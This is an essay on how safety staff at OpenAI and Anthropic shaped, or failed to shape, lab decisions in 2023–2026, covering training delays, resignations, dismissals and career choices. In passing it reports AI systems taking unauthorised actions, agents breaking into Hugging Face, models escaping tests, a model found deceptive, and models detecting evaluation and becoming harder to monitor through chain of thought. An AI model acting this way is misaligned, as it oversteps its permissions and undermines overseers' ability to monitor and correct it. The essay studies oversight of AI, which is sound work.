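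Amodei made the commitment within days of Coxon's resignation, which several of Coxon's colleagues had publicly supported, so staff pressure may explain it. But Anthropic had also just paused some of its training because Claude had taken unauthorised actions, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). Anthropic may also have been preparing a commitment this large for weeks. The White House published its accord with the labs, which recommended similar steps, only after Amodei made the commitment, but the prospect of such rules could still have influenced Anthropic.

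### A training run postponed to January

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November until at least January. He said the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) notes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

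A six-week delay can be a substantial sacrifice. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would give up almost half of its lead. And if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as it was a year ago, it now loses about as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in twelve weeks then.

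Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed to the rise. The delay was less than a week old in early December, so it is too soon to know whether it will last or whether Anthropic will make up the time by training faster later.

Neither Ortutay nor Lotz reports that staff had asked for this delay. More than a thousand people at frontier labs had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but it asked the government to help make a coordinated slowdown possible, rather than asking Anthropic to stop for six weeks. Schulman came closer in a personal comment, where he hoped that labs would start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved, but he worked for another company. Staff may well have pressed Amodei in private, but the public evidence that they caused the delay is weak.

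### What the executives say changed their minds

Executives explain these decisions more simply, saying that the technology became more dangerous and they responded. OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi much the same. In September, Amodei said he wanted to slow down because AI had begun to advance drastically faster since about the summer, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, similar but more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

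The timing supports part of this account. In June, before the petition and Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he also called for mandatory testing of advanced models that month. He had worked on the risks of AI since at least 2016. A chief executive with that history may need little persuasion from his staff. He will also tend to hire people who agree with him, so their agreement does not show who influenced whom.

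However, executives depend on staff for much of what they know about the danger. At OpenAI, safety staff tested GPT-6.1 Astra and reported that it was deceptive. A company without such staff might have released the same model and learned about the problem from its customers. When executives say they were following the evidence, staff may have influenced them by providing it.

Sceptics think the companies were following their interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. A leader would keep its advantage if everyone slowed equally, and strict rules might keep new competitors out. That could explain Anthropic's support for regulation, but it doesn't explain well why Anthropic would accept a delay that only it has to observe. Expected legislation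 explains the delay better. The Democrats had just won control of Congress, where demands for new restrictions were growing, and Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps toward the law he wanted. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, and at other times acts because events force it to, which outsiders can't easily see.

Most of the 2026 decisions came between July and November, when incidents, political pressure and staff protests were all increasing. Brockman's message is more informative because he sent it in June, before the attack on Hugging Face and the public alarm that followed in September. People outside OpenAI were already criticizing Leading the Future, but his message was about the people inside the company.

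The table lists the decisions roughly in order, starting with the one for which the evidence of staff influence is strongest.

| Decision | Evidence for staff influence | Main alternative cause |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman drops his second donation (June 2026) | Fairly strong: employees criticised the donation, and he mentioned its effect on them | His own doubts about the group's spending, and criticism from outside |
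| Labs publish safety frameworks (from 2023) | Fairly strong for the content: safety-minded staff and former staff developed them | The British government's request before its summit |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Moderate: safety staff tested the model, and their head explained the decision | Recent security incidents and outside scrutiny |
| OpenAI backs bills in Illinois and California (2026) | Moderate to weak: employees say they pushed for this | Executives expected regulation and wanted to influence it |
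| Anthropic admits outside evaluators (September 2026) | Weak: staff had publicly supported Coxon's warnings days earlier | Security incidents and faster AI progress |
| OpenAI and Anthropic endorse *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Weak: over 1,100 people signed, but they included senior executives | The attack on Hugging Face a week earlier |
| Anthropic holds out against the Pentagon (2026) | Weak: one report says that researchers complicated a deal | Executives already held the same position |
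| Anthropic postpones a training run (November 2026) | Weak: many staff wanted a way to slow down, but no known request for this delay | Amodei's own view of the risks, and expected legislation |

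## Frontier lab decisions that staff did not change, and the legitimacy they lend

Safety-minded staff have also lost some important arguments at the labs. Several later resigned and explained what had happened, so these defeats are fairly well documented, but mostly from their side.

### OpenAI's board crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors.

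By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint two new independent directors and resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. By Wednesday Altman was returning, and Sutskever and two of the outside directors had lost their seats. Fortune (2024) described the three departing directors as focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

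Employees had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy roughly $1 billion of their shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. That averages about $1.3 million per employee, although recent recruits had little or nothing to sell. The sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if Altman and most of the staff left. But employees may have had other reasons to sign the letter. The board had given them almost no explanation, many of them liked Altman, and it must have been awkward to refuse once nearly everyone else had signed.

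The dispute may not have been mainly about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal and concluded in March 2024 that it did not stem from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was at least part of her complaint.

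The letter meets the attribution test better than any of the 2026 decisions. Staff made a specific written demand and got most of it within two days, although Microsoft and other investors were pressing for the same thing. But staff used their power against the directors who worried most about AGI. The bargaining power Belfield described belongs to employees as a group, so a safety-minded minority can use it only when most of their colleagues agree. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, little more than half the number who signed the letter for Altman, although the company had become much larger.

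### The Superalignment team

Sutskever and Jan Leike ran OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had set up in July 2023 to find a way to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2024), that safety at the company had "taken a back seat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told a reporter that month that it had never received close to 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

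The promise was vaguer than it sounded. If a company promises a team a fifth of its 100,000 chips and has 400,000 chips two years later, the team's 20,000 are only 5% of the total. The promise also covered four years without saying how much the team would get in the first. Managers could therefore have said in early 2024 that they still intended to keep it, but they could hardly say so after they dissolved the team.

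In July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. Altman then announced that the company would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. Outsiders could not check the figure, and those safety efforts could include ordinary work that OpenAI would have had to do anyway, such as stopping a chatbot from giving harmful answers.

OpenAI has since disbanded other teams of this kind. According to The Next Web, its AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader resigned, and OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the second team had only seven members, who moved to other teams. Later in 2026, the company merged its safety work into its research division.

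Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a common pattern at technology companies. Executives give an idealistic team priority for a while, then lose interest and gradually cut its funding. Some members protest publicly. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Kalev and colleagues found that diversity programmes worked best when an employer had made someone responsible for them, which is a reason to worry about this last step. But safety researchers may find it easier to influence the people training the models if they work beside them. The reorganisation should look better a year later if someone senior still has the authority to delay a release for safety reasons.

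### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a promise to pause since its first version in September 2023. If a model approached a dangerous level of ability before Anthropic had suitable safeguards, the company would halt further development or release until it had them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The first version did allow looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly.

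The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, published risk reports with a procedure for outside review, and an appendix of commitments about competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a shift from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

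Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its pledge was competition. According to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), if one developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but it had not.

This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The promise was valuable because the company was supposed to keep it even when doing so became expensive. If the company meant to pause only when others did, it should have said so at the start.

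GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a second reason, which is harder to dismiss. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause, so the company had an incentive not to make that finding. A tester with an ambiguous result would have known that calling it dangerous might delay the company by months. Removing these consequences should make it easier to report the danger honestly, but an honest report no longer forces the company to stop.

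Safety-minded staff may not have lost this argument, since one of them, Holden Karnofsky, led the work on the new policy. Karnofsky has spent years on the risks of advanced AI, and he now considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

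Karnofsky may have learned from two years of experience with the policy, or he may have been looking for reasons to keep up with rivals. The company's argument resembles the belief that Coxon and Zarkesh later described as a trap for its employees. Readers of the online essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether Karnofsky had been consistent, and one cited his earlier report in favour of "if-then" commitments. Records like that report help to detect absorption.

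In the same discussion, one reader wrote that almost every Anthropic employee they had talked to about the policy, other than Karnofsky, had called it an explicit commitment and told them to hold the company accountable for it. If this account is right, staff had vouched for a promise they had no power to enforce. They were probably sincere, which would have made them more convincing.

Anthropic still postponed a training run in November 2026 after dropping the old pledge, but the chief executive chose that delay and no rule required it. Anthropic also keeps changing the rules, and lists three further versions of the policy between April and the end of May 2026.

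### The October 2026 dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 11 September, Korbak wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he could say so. The company dismissed all three on 1 October.

OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three employees it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). But OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident when it told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over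 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not said publicly what information it believes the three mishandled.

They gave their own accounts in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X that Forlini reported:

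- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face incident. He says that the company told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. In his view, talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work.
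- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

More details emerged three weeks later. The investigation began after a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. The company suspected the three of passing on details of its model designs. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered the messaging app Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for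 the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The three deny being the source of the article.

Any company would worry about employees discussing its technology in messages that delete themselves. OpenAI had extra reason to worry because the dismissals followed the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But many people with nothing to hide use Signal's disappearing messages, and according to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Korbak could have broken a rule without knowing it existed. It would help to know what the written rules were in August, and whether OpenAI punished employees outside the safety teams for similar conduct.

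In April 2024, the company had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him rather than warning him because of a memo about its security, an account that *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* discusses. Two similar disputes make it more plausible that OpenAI is quicker to dismiss its critics, but they could also mean that safety researchers talk to outsiders more than other staff do and so break confidentiality rules more often.

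The three researchers had probably already lost a more important argument. They wanted developers to preserve *chain-of-thought monitoring*, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to check whether it is planning something harmful. According to the *Free Press Journal*, OpenAI had reportedly given Astra a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI released Astra even though, according to the letter, Korbak had been looking for the reason models of this class had become harder to monitor.

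Korbak and colleagues also wrote that the dismissals had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They could not measure this from outside, and they had an obvious grievance. But dismissals can frighten people even when the company has good reasons for them. An employee who does not know what the three did wrong can't tell whether her conversations with METR might get her dismissed. Those conversations may have little legal protection, because California's SB 53 does not mention outside evaluators. OpenAI may have legal reasons to keep personnel matters private, but it could publish the rules for working with outside evaluators, as requested in the letter.

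The letter also expresses a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to give METR less access. OpenAI said later in October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. If the assessors get much the same access as OpenAI's employees, as Altman promised in September, this fear was unfounded.

### How safety staff could make a lab more trusted

Some critics of working at frontier labs think safety staff do harm even when they win arguments. Outsiders can't inspect a lab's models, so they have to rely on indirect signs that it is careful. One such sign is that a respected researcher who fears a catastrophe, and could work anywhere, has chosen to work there. That choice may reassure a talented engineer enough to join the lab and make its models more capable. It may also persuade a legislator to let the lab regulate itself, or an investor to buy its shares. The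 reassurance does harm if these people trust the lab more than its conduct deserves.

*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* calls this "safety-washing". It asserts, without data, that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it differs by audience.

The evidence that safety staff lend a lab legitimacy is strongest for recruits. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered Anthropic more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He worked on pretraining, so Anthropic's reputation for safety had brought it someone who made its models more capable. Zarkesh, who also trained models there, had joined with a similarly high opinion of the company. Both accounts are public only because the two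 resigned, and neither shows whether the safety staff or something else, such as the company's published policies, had attracted them.

Careers advisers can add to the effect. Remmelt Ellen, who wrote the essay on safety-washing, complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board called Anthropic an AI safety and research company while advertising lab jobs that seemed to have little to do with safety. 80,000 Hours took down one listing but defended its approach, replying that even a lab job outside safety can be the best step for some readers.

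A cheap survey could measure how a lab's safety team affects recruits. Researchers could describe a lab to a thousand machine-learning students and mention its safety team to a random half. If that half were much more willing to work on making the lab's models more capable, the critics would have quantitative evidence. The labs could also compare applications before and after well-known safety researchers left.

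The evidence about officials is weaker. When senators asked about the 20% commitment, Altman repeated it, two months after OpenAI had dissolved the team that was supposed to get the computing power. His answer doesn't show that the promise reassured the senators. Judges came to accept employers' internal procedures as a sign of fairness, so officials might treat AI labs the same way. But a reputation for safety did not stop the US Federal Trade Commission from investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, after a summer of security incidents.

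Investors do not seem to have minded much when safety staff left. About half of OpenAI's safety-focused employees had gone by August 2024, according to Fortune. That October, investors valued the company at $157 billion, up from $86 billion in the share sale that the board crisis had interrupted. Its revenue had also grown quickly, which might have hidden a small drop in the valuation caused by the departures.

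The best evidence that safety staff reassure the public comes from the departures of Sutskever and Leike. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that the company had to respond with assurances about safety, so their presence had probably reassured some people. The public may also see a selective version of what safety staff find. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research it was appropriate to publish, and that people who wanted to publish on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect".

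Not all research that uses the word "safetywashing" tests this mechanism. A 2024 paper with that title, by Ren, Basart and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. Many of the safety scores rose along with ability, so a lab could present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety. The paper did not measure whether anyone trusted a lab more as a result.

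### What defenders of lab work reply

A company that only wanted to look responsible could do so more cheaply by advertising, funding scholarships or appointing a few famous advisers than by paying a large research staff and giving them chips that it could use for products. Most customers also find talk of human extinction strange, and would probably be more impressed by work on fraud or child safety.

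This is a good reply for the general public. It is less convincing for recruits, because many of the researchers labs compete for worry about catastrophe, as the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest. A real safety team may be worth funding if it helps attract them. Labs also have a commercial reason to employ safety researchers. Ellen points out that methods for inspecting models and making them do what people want can also make those models easier to sell. A lab might therefore employ many of the same people even if nobody outside ever heard of them.

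Safety staff also alarm people. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% over the next decade. Balesni gave a similar estimate while he worked at OpenAI. Such statements are evidence against the view that safety staff serve to reassure the public. Their warnings also get more attention because they work at a lab, so the company's reputation makes its critics more credible too.

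However, when employees criticise their company freely, outsiders may be reassured and conclude that it has little to hide. Korbak himself counted this freedom in OpenAI's favour, but the freedom was a reason to trust the company only while it lasted.

Another reply is that labs would behave worse without these people. One of Ellen's readers argued that if a safety-minded candidate turned down a job, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety would take it, and the safety-washing would continue almost as effectively. The reader also thought that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a persuasive person who takes the danger seriously can shift what everyone else thinks. This is possible, but that person can also be absorbed and come to share the organisation's views.

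Ellen answered that people should treat the choice as partly collective. If a whole community of safety researchers stopped working at the labs and said why, the public would notice. Ellen would rather see the labs hire less talented people who look less trustworthy. This is risky because the labs would lose many of the people who find faults in their models, as well as some of the public's trust. Governments would then have to use the public's alarm to restrict the labs before the loss of those people did serious damage. The 2024 departures from OpenAI did not lead to such restrictions, although they were much less coordinated than Ellen's proposal.

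Both sides can also count a researcher's harms and benefits inconsistently. Suppose a lab has 200 safety researchers. If one leaves, the lab can replace her, and hardly any recruit or regulator will notice. Everyone will notice if 150 leave, but the lab will have lost most of the people who test its models. A critic who blames one researcher for the legitimacy that all 200 provide should also credit her with everything they achieve together. Likewise, a defender who calls her contribution to the lab's reputation negligible has to consider that her influence on its decisions may be negligible too. Someone as well known as Christiano is a different case, because his name alone may reassure people and the company may find him much harder to ignore.

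## Deciding whether to join, stay or leave

One safety researcher among 200 has little effect on her lab's reputation or its decisions. She may have more effect by leaving, or by making her managers believe she might. Hirschman's theory of exit and voice is about when each works.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman started from a puzzle about Nigeria's state railway. Lorries had taken much of its business, which should have forced it to improve, but it still ran badly. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service had switched first. The government covered the railway's losses, so it could manage without their money, and the customers who remained complained less.

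An institution can lose its internal critics through resignations. Suppose 100 people work on safety at a lab, and 20 of them would fight a reckless release. If those 20 resign, the lab still has 80% of its safety staff but nobody who would fight such a release. Their replacements may not fight it either, because people who share the views of those who left will be wary of applying.

Managers can ignore objections if they know that nobody will leave over them. A threat to leave is strongest when the employee could easily go elsewhere and the employer would lose a lot if she did. These conditions do not always occur together. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, who studied customers rather than employees, point out that a company with little competition makes more profit from each customer, so it has more reason to keep one who complains, even though she has fewer places to go. For now, the best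 AI researchers can easily go elsewhere, and their employers would lose a lot if they did.

Hirschman's third concept, *loyalty*, is an attachment that makes people stay longer than they otherwise would, which gives their objections time to work. A loyal employee's threat to resign may also alarm her managers more, because they know she would rather stay. But if she is so loyal that she would never leave, she has no threat to make. Drawing on Thomson's article about the doubters in the Johnson White House, Hirschman noted that an official who accepts the role of house critic gives up his strongest weapon in advance, the threat to resign in protest.

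People can leave some institutions without fully escaping their effects. A parent who moves her child to a private school still has to live among people whom the public schools taught badly. Likewise, a researcher who resigns because her lab might cause a global catastrophe would still suffer it if it happened. Hirschman thought that people in this position were choosing whether to exercise voice from inside or outside. A researcher who resigns quietly and joins a software start-up loses her influence at the lab without using her new freedom to criticise it.

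### Officials who resigned in protest

*Resignation in Protest* (Weisband and Franck, 1975) covers American officials who resigned during the twentieth century. Weisband and Franck counted a resignation as a protest if the official criticised the government clearly and under their own name, at any time from six months before leaving to two years after. Only 8.7% did so, according to Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*. About 12% of the protesters returned to government, compared with 36% of the others, and 3% regained a post as senior as the one they had left, compared with 20% of the others.

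British officials faced no such penalty. More than half of those who resigned did so publicly, and 45% of them later held a post at least as senior, compared with 42% of those who resigned quietly. Weisband and Franck attribute this to the British system, in which ministers who resign keep their seats in Parliament. They still have a job, a platform and a chance of returning to office. By the same reasoning, lab employees should find it easier to resign publicly if respectable organisations outside the labs are ready to hire them.

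Shapiro doubted that the figures proved much, because an American who resigned in protest might have stayed out of government after another party won the White House, or might no longer have wanted to go back. People who resign quietly can also be principled. Dean Acheson left Franklin Roosevelt's administration in 1933 over economic policy, but he did so quietly because he thought the elected president had a right to set his own policy. He later became secretary of state.

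Weisband and Franck believed that protest resignations improved public debate even when the policy stayed the same, so they did not judge a resignation by whether it changed policy. The best-known American case did have large effects. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered Elliot Richardson, the attorney general, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, refused and left. Their departure helped force Nixon to surrender his White House tapes and accept a new prosecutor, and it prompted the first steps toward the impeachment inquiry.

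The next official in line, Robert Bork, also opposed the dismissal but carried it out. He feared that a chain of resignations would cripple the Justice Department, and both Richardson and Ruckelshaus had urged him to stay. Bork kept Cox's staff at work and appointed Leon Jaworski to lead them. The public anger that followed the resignations might have achieved less if the investigation had not continued.

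Other protests achieved little for years. In the early 1990s, four young American diplomats publicly resigned one after another over American policy on Bosnia, at a time when such resignations had been rare since the Vietnam War (The Intercept, 2017). The United States did not intervene decisively until 1995.

### Threatening to resign together

In *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, Clark (2021) counted more than 100 officials who resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first term. Most held part-time positions, typically on advisory boards, so they gave up much less than a career. A partial walkout can achieve very little. For example, six of the 20 members of a presidential council on HIV/AIDS resigned in June 2017, and six months later Trump dismissed everyone who had stayed.

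Threats to resign sometimes worked better. In March 2004, the Justice Department's leaders concluded that a surveillance programme was illegal and threatened to resign if President Bush renewed it. Bush changed the programme. In January 2021, Trump planned to replace the acting attorney general with someone who would help him overturn the election he had lost. He backed down when the department's other senior appointees threatened to resign together.

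Both groups were senior, wanted one specific thing and acted before the president had carried out his plan. They also had a legal argument, which few lab employees would have. Nobody knows how many such threats failed, because neither a president who ignores a threat to resign nor the officials who then stay have any reason to publicise it. But threatening to resign can work at a lab, since OpenAI's staff used it to bring back Altman in 2023.

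Clark also describes Erica Newland, a junior Justice Department lawyer who came to regret staying. She thought she could limit the damage by narrowing Trump's orders and correcting their worst inaccuracies. She later decided that this work had made orders such as the travel ban easier for judges to accept, and that she and her colleagues should have refused to do it. A safety researcher could face the same problem if she fixes just enough of a model's faults for her lab to justify releasing it.

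### Departures from the labs in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma, publicly resigned within about a week of each other in February 2026. The resignations made the news but had no obvious effect on either company. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR, the independent evaluator. He thought that even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, and that the tools to do it could be built. He doubted that politicians would act while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening, since a lab could lose control of its models without the public ever knowing. He hoped METR could show that independent checks are possible. His move is close to what Hirschman called voice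 from outside, and it draws on what he learned at Anthropic.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September and said on X that both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have owned any of its shares. Most people who had resigned in protest before him left after years of work, presumably with their shares. Coxon still had a stake in OpenAI, so he had not given up all his financial interest in the industry.

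Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected it would have to cut corners if the race continued, and he was disturbed that models could now detect when people were testing them. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of misconduct at Anthropic, but better evidence that someone who had seen the work firsthand thought the whole race too dangerous to join.

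David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The company had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang on 1 October, so it lost four people with experience of its safety work in a short time. Hirschman described this risk, though three of the four did not choose to leave.

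### Why Coxon's statement spread

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for years, and hardly anyone outside the industry had noticed.

By September, events had prepared the public for the resignation. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that in July, models had escaped from tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic and broken into other companies' systems. Americans were also protesting against data centres across the country that month. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground.

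Coxon also had support from people who still worked at Anthropic. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that Coxon was correct, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger's support made it hard for Anthropic to suggest that Coxon had misunderstood something or wanted attention, as companies usually can when a critic resigns. Nolan also notes that earlier rebukes had mostly concerned OpenAI, whereas Anthropic had presented itself as the lab most worried about safety.

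Publicity also helped the post spread. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked AI safety groups to share the post, but thinks he was sincere and that nobody expected it to spread so far. Lambert considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he had no reason to flatter Coxon.

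Coxon's sacrifice of his shares probably did little to start the surge, because he revealed it to Axios only after the post had spread. It may have made people more willing to believe him later.

One event isn't enough to test these explanations separately. But they suggest that a researcher who resigns with the same words in a quiet month, without colleagues to confirm them, would get a reception more like the one in February.

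### What changed afterwards

Coxon's resignation post had its clearest effect on other insiders. Benton had already left Anthropic without explaining his reasons in detail, and wrote that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more. Hubinger and Samuel Marks responded to Coxon's warning with their own. All three were probably worried already, but Coxon's post prompted them to say so to a much larger audience.

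It is harder to credit Coxon with changes in what the labs did. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training before Coxon resigned, because of the July incidents. Those incidents could also explain Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators.

Governments also began to act. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered Coxon's resignation on 15 September, a new dialogue on AI between the United States and China on 29 September, and a White House accord with six AI companies on 13 October. Diplomats seldom arrange such a dialogue in two weeks, so some of this work had probably started earlier, but the surge in public attention may have made it easier to finish.

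### Published advice on joining and leaving

80,000 Hours says the decision depends on the job, the company and the person. It recommends some work on safety research, security and safety policies. It advises against most other jobs at frontier labs, including engineering that makes models more capable, unless the candidate has great confidence in the lab's leaders. It also warns against taking a job mainly in the hope of changing a lab's culture, though candidates can treat that as a bonus.

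80,000 Hours is not convinced by many applicants' reasoning that somebody else would do the same harm if they turned the job down. A lab offers someone a job because it expects her to do it better than the next candidate, and doing harmful work better causes more harm.

A researcher who was about to join a lab's safety team collected arguments for and against doing so. An employee's managers are supposed to promote her work, whereas outsiders have to get someone at a lab to notice their ideas and act on them. But many capable people want these jobs, so the next candidate might be nearly as good, and most of the promising approaches to safety began outside the labs.

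If the next candidate would have been nearly as good, the person who takes the job adds little safety but also does little extra harm. If the next candidate would have been much worse, both effects are larger. People often apply this reasoning to only one side of the argument. For example, an applicant may assume she is irreplaceable when she estimates how much she would improve safety, but it is inconsistent to then dismiss her effect on the AI race because someone else would have taken the job.

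Some opponents of lab work advise everyone against it. They expect labs to share their most sensitive information only with senior staff, so a newcomer who hopes to raise the alarm may never see the evidence. She can also probably raise it only once, because afterwards the company will keep her away from anything important. She will be tempted to wait for proof that outsiders cannot dismiss, which may never come. They add that anyone good enough to do research at a frontier lab could do good research elsewhere. These are strong arguments against taking a junior post in order to blow the whistle, but much weaker reasons for senior people to leave, who already have the access that a newcomer lacks.

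Bengio addressed people who already had such jobs. He admitted he had spent years avoiding the thought that his research might do harm. He thought the labs' chief executives talked about having a choice but did not act as if they had one. He asked researchers to join nonprofits such as LawZero, which he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

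Bengio was therefore recruiting for his own organisation, which gives readers a reason to check his optimism. He also wrote that he did not expect governments to regulate the labs sufficiently in time, even though the companies were asking for regulation. If he is right, a wave of resignations cannot do much good by prompting new laws. His case then depends mostly on whether LawZero and similar groups can produce something useful before the labs build something disastrous. These groups would have far less money than the labs, which have offered individual researchers pay packages about as large as LawZero's grant.

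Hubinger has chosen to stay and to warn the public from inside. He has worked on these problems for almost a decade, and Benton, whom he managed, is sure he means what he says about the risk. At Anthropic, at least, people can stay without keeping quiet. But Hubinger has not publicly named anything that would make him resign. Unless he has told his managers privately what would, they can let him speak without changing what they do.

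### An estimate with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show which of these disagreements matter most for a particular job:

**Net effect = (added chance × value) − speed-up − legitimacy**

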